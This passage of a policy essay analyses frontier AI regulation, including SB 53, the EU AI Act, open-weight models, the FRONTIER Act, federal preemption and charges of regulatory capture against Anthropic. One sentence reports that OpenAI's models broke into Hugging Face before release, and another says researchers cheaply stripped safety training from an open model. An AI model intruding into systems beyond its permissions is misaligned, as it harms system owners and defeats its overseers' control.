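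He also misdescribes the burden when he complains about basic functions. The duties in SB 1047 fell mainly on the developer of the base model, not on each business that used it. The blogger Mowshowitz replies in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill's safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

The EU's experience gives some support to Anthropic's view that regulating models is more practical than regulating uses. The EU does both, but it has postponed some of its rules on uses. The National Law Review reports that rules for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys have been delayed until August 2028, while those for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Each kind of use needs its own technical standards, and the EU's were late. This is a reason to regulate models first, but not to ignore uses. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to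 regulate how businesses and individuals use AI.

Another approach is to regulate the company. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). The rules could apply to companies that spend above a certain amount on AI research. Many dangers come from how a company behaves as a whole, including how it protects its secrets and uses models internally. A duty on the company would also have applied when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which happened before the models were released.

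A trigger based on the company alone could cover a retailer that spends $1 billion a year on AI that recommends shoes, and miss a small laboratory that trains a dangerous model. This is why the American laws and Anthropic's framework combine the two tests. The California and Illinois laws and the federal bill also count a company together with its affiliates, so that a developer can't escape the rules by moving its models into a subsidiary with no revenue. Once a company qualifies, there is little reason to limit its duties to one model at a time, so Anthropic's framework calls for a risk report on all the models a developer offers.

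### Open-weight models

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that regulation should neither favour nor disfavour such models, except where uniform tests show that they are riskier or less risky than others. It said that if they pose unique risks, for instance because anyone can retrain them, the law should give their developers an incentive to address those risks.

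Even neutral tests will eventually favor closed models over open ones. If two models have the same dangerous knowledge, the developer of the closed one can filter requests, ban customers, fix weaknesses after release or withdraw the model. The developer of the open one can do none of this once people have copies. In the *BadLlama* experiment of 2023, researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. If the legal test is how much risk remains after safeguards, the closed model may pass, but the open one will probably fail.

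That outcome is fair if the difference in risk is real. But above some level of ability, a neutral rule amounts to a ban on releasing weights, which Anthropic didn't spell out. One drawback of such a ban is that outside researchers, who can examine an open model directly, would have to take much of what a closed developer says on trust.

Existing rules handle the problem unevenly. The EU exempts some open-source models from certain duties, but not those with systemic risk, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that much compute would cost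 about $46 million at the prices above, so someone who strips out the safeguards for $200 would fall far below the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act more usefully lists the release of weights among the changes that can count as a "substantial modification" of a model and so require a new report on its risks. The developer then has to reassess those risks just before releasing the weights, which it can't undo. Anthropic's 2026 framework has no provision on open weights. In extreme cases its agency could order a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, but the developer of an open model couldn't do that once the weights were public.

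### What compliance costs

Anthropic accepted in 2024 that regulation would impose some cost, and aimed to keep it "small and manageable". It gave no figure, but said its safety research had repeatedly helped its other research.

Published estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, differ widely. In 2021 the European Commission estimated €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5% to 9% of the system's price in total. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, estimated up to €400,000 for a business with a turnover of €10 million. Much of the gap depends on whether the business has to set up a quality-management system from scratch. Neither source was neutral, since the Commission was defending its own proposal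 and the think tank opposed it.

These estimates are a poor guide to the cost of testing a frontier model, but they do support Anthropic's case for regulating models. Rules on the costliest models put the expense on a few rich companies, rather than on the thousands of businesses, many of them small, that rules on uses would cover. If a developer needed twenty people at $500,000 each to comply, it would spend $10 million a year. That is 0.05% of the large developer's revenue in the example above, 2% for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and 25% for the small developer.

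Real costs could be higher, since security alone occupied about 5% of Anthropic's staff in May 2025. But a disclosure law mostly requires documents that the leading developers already write, so twenty people may be an overestimate. The cost of a delayed release is harder to estimate and could be far larger, but none of the three state laws requires a delay.

### Deepfakes, discrimination and other present harms

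The most common complaint about focusing on catastrophes is that AI already hurts people in other ways. A law about biological weapons doesn't help someone who finds a fake pornographic image of herself online or loses a job because of a biased screening program. Anthropic replied that the post was about risks that existing regulation handles poorly and that appear in models with very high computing needs. It pointed to its work on elections and with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, for nearer problems, but didn't mention discrimination.

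The first half of that reply is weak, because existing regulation also handled deepfakes poorly in October 2024, when the United States had no federal law against publishing sexual ones. The second half is much better. A small model on a home computer can make a convincing fake, so a law that covers only models trained with at least 10^26 operations would miss most of the problem. Discrimination depends on the setting, such as a bank or an HR department, so rules on uses suit it well. Anthropic's argument against such rules doesn't apply to a program that only ranks job applicants.

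Governments have passed separate laws on specific AI risks. Newsom wrote in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. The EU banned AI systems designed to produce realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. A combined law is also possible. In Illinois, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill introduced by Representative Daniel Didech, would require frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection. But a broader law quickly gets more complicated, and this bill needs two definitions of who is covered.

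SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophe counts only damage from a "single incident", so it leaves out harm spread across many incidents. That omission is hard to defend. If criminals used a frontier model to cheat a million people out of $2,000 each in separate frauds, they would take $2 billion, twice the law's threshold for a catastrophe. These losses would not count, even though the same developer's model was used in every fraud.

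## Federal law, state law and other countries

In October 2024, Anthropic preferred that Congress write the rules. It argued that a federal law would be uniform across the country, could draw on the federal government's expertise in bioterrorism and cybersecurity, and would strengthen the government's position in international negotiations. But Anthropic doubted that Congress would act fast enough, so it recommended working on federal and state laws in parallel, with the states as a backstop.

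A federal law can also preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject. Anthropic mentioned this possibility in one sentence and set no conditions for it. It hoped that other countries would adopt similar rules and recognise each other's, so that companies operating in many places would face lower overall costs.

Anthropic was right to doubt that Congress would act quickly enough. It did not discuss the possibility that the federal government would try to override state regulation before putting a federal alternative in place.

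### Washington against the state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. It would have blocked state rules without creating federal ones. Amodei called it "too blunt", and several Republican governors asked Congress to drop it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Supporters of preemption then tried to use the annual defence bill but withdrew the proposal after strong public opposition, according to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*.

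President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and the privacy group EPIC both pointed out that an executive order can't repeal a state law. Trump needed Congress to override state laws, and in a framework published on 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt them.

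The administration had more success with individual states. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill used the same thresholds as California's SB 53 and would have required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. A House committee approved it without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

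Colorado passed a much broader AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Three weeks later the governor signed a replacement that dropped the original duty of care and risk assessments. *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, a conservative newsletter essay by lockestep1776, attributes the change to pressure from the lawsuit. That is plausible, but Colorado had already postponed the law twice, so the state might have weakened it anyway.

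### The law on 30 April 2026

Anthropic's eighteen months ended while Colorado was still rewriting its law. This was the position on the last day:

| Place | On 30 April 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 in force since 1 January | – |
| New York | RAISE Act signed and amended, but not in force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | No frontier law; SB 315 still before the legislature | Governor signed it on 6 July |
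| Utah | No frontier law; HB 286 had failed | Fiefia plans to reintroduce it |
| Colorado | Broad AI law on the books, but not in force | Replaced on 14 May by rules on disclosure and records |
| Congress | No law on frontier safety | A draft in June and a bill in July, neither of which had become law by December |
| EU | AI Act's duties for general-purpose models in force since August 2025 | Power to fine from August 2026 |

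The only US law in force on catastrophic risks from frontier models was therefore a disclosure law. California had met the deadline four months early, though without the outside verification Anthropic had asked for. State law did serve as a backstop, but if California had failed again, as it had with SB 1047, no American law of this kind would have been in force when Claude Mythos Preview appeared. The EU had broader duties in force earlier, although for the first year its regulator couldn't fine anyone for breaking them.

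On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is a set of voluntary promises that no court can enforce. Anthropic had argued in 2024 that voluntary policies were not enough, because society would want reassurance that companies were keeping their promises.

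### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious attempt at a federal law began five weeks after the deadline. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, 98 of them Republicans, signed a letter opposing the ban on state regulation. They expected technology companies to use the ban in court to get state laws struck down.

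Obernolte and Trahan responded with the much narrower FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. It has three tiers of duties, and each developer must also meet those of the tiers below:

| Developer | Duties |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; undergo a yearly compliance audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
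| Very large | Hire a licensed verifier to judge continuously whether its safeguards are good enough |

According to the summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is loose because the summary sets no upper limit on the risk, so a developer with high hopes for curing diseases could use it to justify a considerable chance of disaster. But the verifier, unlike the Illinois auditor, would have to judge whether the safeguards work.

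The bill would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license the verifiers and write the detailed rules. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, after which the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

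The penalty for most violations would be up to $1 million a day, so a breach that lasted a month could cost $30 million, thirty times SB 53's maximum for a violation. State attorneys general who opted in could also enforce the federal duties.

In return, Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases and apply their general laws. These limits satisfied the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had objected to the June draft and now backs the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

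The word "new" makes the clause ambiguous. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws the clause targets, but all three were enacted before the bill was introduced. A company would argue that Congress meant to displace them, and a state would argue that the obligations in its law weren't new. The summary mentions no end date for the clause, so the July version is narrower than the three-year freeze but might last much longer.

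### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. For example, if the federal deadline for reporting an incident were five days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but the federal deadline would override California's 15-day one.

Other comparisons would be harder. A state might require tougher audits than the federal law but impose smaller fines, and someone would have to decide which law is more protective. A court could compare the laws as a whole or provision by provision, and the two methods would sometimes give different answers. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it isn't clear how the bill would handle such cases.

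A federal floor would greatly help people in states that have no frontier law, but it would do little for developers who want a single rulebook. Stricter state rules, which would add real costs, would still apply. A company that meets a strict federal rule will usually meet a weaker state rule too, so removing the weaker rule would save it little more than paperwork.

### Anthropic's condition and its own draft

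Anthropic wrote one sentence about preemption in 2024, and by June 2026 it had become much more cautious. In its framework that month, it wrote that Congress should not displace state law without passing a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework. Even then, Anthropic wanted preemption to cover only the specific functions Congress had chosen to take over, and wanted courts to resolve ambiguities in favour of the states. It also opposed giving companies immunity from state lawsuits for complying with the federal law.

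The July version of the FRONTIER Act did not meet this condition. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, compared with 10^25 in the framework, and it lets the government suspend a model only if the risk is imminent, while the framework would let an agency act on a "significant risk". The bill's orders are stronger in that they can cover development and internal use, but Anthropic had asked for a law that matched all of its strongest measures.

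The draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress by October fell even further short.

| Proposal | State laws that would give way | Could a state still suspend a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | None, unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Yes, unless a strong federal law takes over that function |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | The clause does not specifically prevent it |
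| Anthropic's draft, October | Much the same | Not because of catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act outline, November | Only those weaker than the federal law | Stricter state laws would survive |

The last column shows the most important difference between the draft and the July bill. As Hashim reported, Anthropic's draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. It would have let the federal government block models, but that power would have been very hard to use. By Anthropic's own test from June, the draft was too weak to displace any state law.

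Anthropic's Anthony Cimino promised to revise the draft's wording and defended its aim, saying that any preemption should be "scalpel-like" and that the draft did not affect child protection, whistleblower laws or liability under state common law. The revision would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. His full statement appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

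Cimino also claimed that Anthropic had said "since 2024" that only a very strong federal standard should override state law, but the October 2024 post contains no such condition. His better argument was that some members of Congress will not support new federal rules unless the bill also limits regulation somewhere else. If he is right, any federal law may have to include some preemption. Mowshowitz had already objected, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, that Anthropic was offering, while Republicans still controlled Congress, to accept preemption in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement.

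On 30 November Amodei went further than these bills, asking for evaluators embedded in each company and a waiting period before a new model can be used to help build the next one. If Anthropic still holds to its June condition and now considers these measures necessary, it should oppose any weaker federal law that would preempt state law. A federal minimum standard would avoid most of the conflict, because states could keep their stricter rules.

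### How much of a patchwork there is

The industry's main complaint is that companies will have to follow fifty different sets of rules. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, has cited 1,200 state bills on AI in a single year. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on the association's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

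The number of bills exaggerates how fragmented state AI law is. Commonplace counts 1,136 bills for 2025, of which 136 became law, and only 26 of those laws regulated private use or development of AI. Three state laws covered the catastrophic risks in Anthropic's proposal, with nearly the same list of duties and the same thresholds for large developers.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave better examples at a debate on 1 December. He said some online safety laws make companies verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data they need to do it, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He also warned that small businesses would suffer most. But these problems come largely from laws that the FRONTIER Act would leave in place, and the frontier laws exempt small businesses from their main duties.

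A stronger case for a federal law starts from the fact, noted in lockestep1776's essay, that a developer trains a frontier model once, in one place, and then sells it everywhere. Utah has a clear interest in regulating a chatbot sold to a teenager in Salt Lake City, but no single state has an obvious claim to regulate the training run. From January 2027, a Californian company covered by both laws will have to report most serious incidents within New York's 72 hours, so New York's legislature will in effect have set the deadline for California. Companies can easily manage that difference, but complying would be much harder if one state required a developer to retrain a model and another forbade it to release the result.

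Anthropic's point about federal expertise also holds up. California's incident reports go to an office that mainly handles emergencies such as fires and earthquakes, while the scientists who know about nuclear weapons work for the federal government. But it has spent little on AI expertise. Its centre for testing AI models, CAISI, has a budget of $15 million a year, which the June draft would have raised to $100 million, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

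State legislators mostly answer that they are acting while Congress is not. "I am mildly interested in what the federal government's doing," the Pennsylvania Republican Tracy Pennycuick told NPR for *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), adding that it takes too long. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, would like a strong federal law but wants states to keep their powers until one exists. Her view is close to Anthropic's position in 2024.

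Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and the description fits frontier AI. New York adopted most of California's law, Illinois added a yearly audit, and Obernolte and Trahan put an audit into their bill. A freeze in 2025 would have stopped the states before they produced anything for Congress to copy. Fiefia accepts, however, that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks Anthropic wanted Congress to regulate. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, would let Congress set a common standard by matching the strongest state protections. Courts would then apply the ordinary rule that federal law prevails where it directly conflicts with state law.

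### Recognition between countries

There has been less progress toward the mutual recognition Anthropic hoped for. The company backed the EU's code of practice as well as the three state laws, and a developer can reuse much of the same safety policy for all of them. The FRONTIER Act would encourage this by directing developers to draw on widely accepted international methods. But mutual recognition also requires a regulator to accept a check done under another country's rules, and the checks differ too much for that. An Illinois auditor examines whether a company followed its policy, while an evaluator under the EU code tests the model itself, so neither report could replace the other.

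The June draft had a title that covered international cooperation. The FRONTIER Act has no section on it.

Anthropic's argument about negotiations has been partly tested. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei applauded. The United States had no federal law on frontier models at the time, so talks clearly don't depend on one. But the US government can't reliably keep a promise about what American developers will do without some legal power over them. If it ever wants to agree on limits for training or releasing models, it will need the kind of law Anthropic asked for.

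### After the November elections

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their vote, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

These majorities are not large enough to pass a law over Trump's objections. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

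This makes the form of preemption a hard choice for Trahan. A floor suits Democrats who want to protect the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but it denies Republicans and the industry the main thing they hoped to gain. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of November, and she may go ahead without him. If Congress has not passed the current bill by early January, it will lapse, and she would have to introduce the new version as a new bill.

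Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several competing proposals in Congress, including Representative Ted Lieu's plan to require a way to shut down AI systems and a bill Representative Ro Khanna is preparing against models that can improve themselves. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House and wants federal safety standards with independent verification. More than two dozen members of Congress from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety.

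The states may still be faster. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more state governments. In Utah, four months after the White House opposed his bill, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session.

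## The charge of regulatory capture

Critics of Anthropic's proposals often attack the company's motives too. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reportedly dismissed the October 2024 post as a "naked grab for regulatory capture". He thinks Anthropic wants rules that its rivals can't afford to follow. Many safety advocates instead suspect that it wants rules too mild to affect its own business.

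### Too heavy for rivals

Andreessen had been making a general version of the argument since 2023, when he called the big companies that want AI regulation "bootleggers" (Confino 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*). The word comes from a theory about bans on selling alcohol. Baptists campaigned for the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited because the bans removed their legal competition. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists.

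David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in October 2025, two weeks after California enacted SB 53. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In August 2026 he added that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues for model approval.

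The Townhall opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains how such a strategy would work. Audits have a fixed cost, which a large company can easily absorb but a startup may not be able to. Liability grows with the harm a product does, so it would weigh more on the biggest sellers. The column observes that Amodei's September essay on pacing calls for audits but doesn't mention product liability. It describes Meta as the most exposed competitor because Meta's open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. As a precedent, it cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for forty years without approving a new major carrier.

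### Too light to hurt

The opposite charge dates from July 2024, when Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 only if legislators removed most of the state's power to act before a catastrophe. In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, Lovely (2024) quotes a researcher at a leading AI company who said safety colleagues there were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". Vox reported "major disappointment" among groups that had expected the company to welcome oversight. Anthropic also belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. Still, Lovely called Anthropic's position the closest thing to industry support, and Wiener said he liked most of its suggestions.

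The complaint resurfaced when a draft bill leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz thought the draft looked intentional. He concluded that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against it than about the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who had proposed regulating whole companies instead of models, called the bill "astonishingly bad".

### What counts as capture

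Under a broad definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), regulatory capture is any process "through which special interests affect state intervention". By that standard, Andreessen Horowitz's letter against SB 1047 was as much an attempt at capture as Anthropic's letter asking for changes. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, gives a narrower definition that is more useful here, in which industry co-opts regulation "to prioritize private over public welfare".

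In interviews, 17 experts on AI policy mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind, in which the European Commission took up the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act. So researchers' general concern is closer to the safety advocates' charge than to Andreessen's. But the experts interviewed gave opinions about the industry as a whole, which can't establish what Anthropic was doing.

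Fifteen of the 17 experts mentioned agenda-setting as a method of capture, 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. Agenda-setting is a good description of what Anthropic did. It wrote a safety policy, called it a prototype for regulation, and saw legislators adopt much of its structure. None of this requires bad faith. Ball points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that capture need not be corrupt. Officials who know little about frontier models ask the people who know most, many of whom work for the developers.

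If Anthropic's motives affect its proposals, they should leave traces in what it asks for. The three explanations predict different things:

| Test | It wants to burden rivals | It wants weak rules | It mainly wants safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Small and open-weight developers pay most | Nobody pays much | The largest developers pay most |
| Who is exempt? | As few rivals as possible | Hardly matters, since compliance is easy | Developers of harmless models |
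| Does the law copy Anthropic's practice? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the practice is good |
| How does it treat stricter rules? | Backs those that rivals can't meet | Resists them | Backs those that work |
| Does it accept costs? | Only if rivals bear more | No | Yes |

Critics mention the third test most, but it is nearly useless for choosing among the three explanations. SB 53 resembles Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as all three predict. The resemblance also gives Anthropic little advantage over OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which had similar policies.

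### Startups and open models

The exemptions for smaller companies are evidence against Andreessen's and Sacks's charge. Replying to Sacks in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) pointed out that the main duties in SB 53 apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of startups are Anthropic's customers, so harming them "makes no sense for us". This second argument is weaker because startups that train competing models are not among those customers.

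The fixed-cost argument is correct about companies just above the $500 million revenue threshold. Compliance costs of $10 million a year would take 2% of such a company's revenue but only about 0.015% of Anthropic's, which was running at about $65 billion a year in the summer of 2026. But a company of that size with a frontier model has already spent far more than $10 million on chips, so the compliance cost is unlikely to keep it out of the market.

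Amodei made a similar argument in a long social media post in August 2026. He said AI tends to concentrate power because bigger models need more computing power, not because of regulation (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He also said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, defended him by pointing to San Francisco, where more than 3,000 restaurants compete despite having to follow many rules. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because opening a restaurant is cheap and there are already only a handful of frontier developers.

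Anthropic's later proposals are less favourable to challengers. Its June 2026 framework would fully cover a well-funded laboratory even if it had no revenue. This has a good safety reason, but such a laboratory is also the most plausible new rival. According to iXBT, a Russian technology site, Sacks said the lower threshold in the October draft could affect much of Silicon Valley and harm startups. That would be a serious problem if the draft lacked a size test like the framework's.

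Open-weight developers have more reason to worry. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

Amodei replied on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese ones. He wrote that such a ban would protect US AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal", and that criminals would ignore it. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disputed the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, since a new virus might spread long before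 anyone could produce a vaccine.

That answers the accusation that he wants a ban, but Anthropic could still profit from what he does support. A developer that can't withdraw its model has a harder time passing a uniform safety test. He also wants tighter controls on selling chips to China and a crackdown on companies that distil other developers' models on an industrial scale. Both measures would hold back some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. They would also slow authoritarian governments, which he calls his main concern, and the two effects can't be separated.

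The behaviour of the other large developers is better evidence against the charge. If transparency laws kept out newcomers, they would protect OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic, and both companies should have welcomed them. Instead, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts, OpenAI told the federal government that state rules could impose "burdensome compliance requirements", and Google asked it to override state laws on frontier models. Ball also notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades.

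Sacks raised a different danger in September 2026, when he accused the leading companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel". Amodei had proposed that they slow down together and said government help with the discussions would be useful for antitrust reasons. Competitors who agree on how fast to develop products do need watching. But a slowdown that bound only the leaders would help the companies behind them catch up, so it would protect Anthropic's position only if it bound those companies too.

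### What its support has cost

Anthropic was the only major AI developer to back SB 53, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). Its support had little direct cost, because Anthropic already published most of what the law required and the maximum fine for a violation was about 75 minutes of its revenue at the time. The political damage was greater, since supporting the bill brought the company into open conflict with the White House. Jack Clark, the co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called Sacks's attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

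Anthropic's record on stricter rules is mixed. In 2024 it opposed the strongest parts of SB 1047, and its July 2025 transparency proposal included no outside check. It later supported the Illinois law, which requires a yearly audit, and in June 2026 it asked for an agency that could block Anthropic's own models. The October draft withdrew much of that. A company that wanted only weak rules would have had little reason to publish the June framework, which gave critics a standard for judging the draft.

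Charlie Bullock of LawAI offered a more charitable explanation for the draft. He thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly in the powers to write rules and to shut down models in an emergency. Those are also the powers that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Anthropic had reason to fear such abuse. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration barred the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

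Bullock's explanation would account for a judge's involvement, but it does much less to explain the high damage threshold or the self-certified evaluators. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said that the draft left out some of what the company wanted and that some ideas were still too new to put into legal language. As Mowshowitz replied, people who circulate a bill are understood to be asking for what is in it.

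The June suspension also complicates the theory that Anthropic spreads fear for profit. According to a Financial Times analysis reported in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), about five in every thousand words from the company and Amodei in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, roughly eight times the rate for OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The article also reports critics' claim that these warnings helped to bring about the ban on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. If so, any strategy of profiting from fear backfired badly. Anthropic may still have had such a strategy, since companies can misjudge the effects of their warnings, and a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff.

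### Lobbying and election money

Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). In California it spent at least $90,000 in a year promoting policies that favour data-centre construction. It therefore lobbies for ordinary commercial interests as well as for safety rules, as expected of a company that needs enormous computing power.

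In February 2026, Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports election candidates who favour AI safeguards. Its opponents had more money. Leading the Future, a political network that opposes state AI rules, started in 2025 with over $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta put $65 million into politics and later withdrew $25 million.

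These sums show who had the bigger budget, but they are little evidence of whether anyone was trying to capture regulation. A company might pay to elect supporters of AI rules because it believes in the rules or because the rules suit it. The amounts do make it hard to argue that Anthropic's spending decided the debate.

Townhall has a better argument about money that doesn't appear in lobbying records. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two early investors in Anthropic, also fund groups that campaign for AI safety. Sacks claims that METR, which Amodei named as the kind of evaluator that should work inside AI companies, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Safety advocates have attacked Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 and its draft bill despite the shared funders. But an evaluator has to be independent of the company it evaluates, and a law could require evaluators to disclose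 such ties or bar them from evaluating companies they have ties to.

The accusers have interests as well. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and xAI (Hays, 2024, *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*), and Andreessen sits on Meta's board. Gizmodo mocked Sacks for worrying about capture while he was both a technology investor and a government technology adviser. On the other side, Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that has invested in it. A LessWrong post calls it *Reverse regulatory capture* when an industry uses the charge of capture to avoid any regulation. The tactic works because people who distrust big companies are the most likely to believe the charge.

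### Whether the motive matters

Even if Anthropic wanted SB 53 purely to gain an advantage, the law would still require the same safety reports and exempt the same small companies. Similarly, when bootleggers joined Baptists in supporting bans on alcohol sales, their motives did not make alcohol any less harmful. Conversely, a sincere company could propose a law that failed, and the October draft would be just as hard to use if Anthropic had written it with the best intentions.

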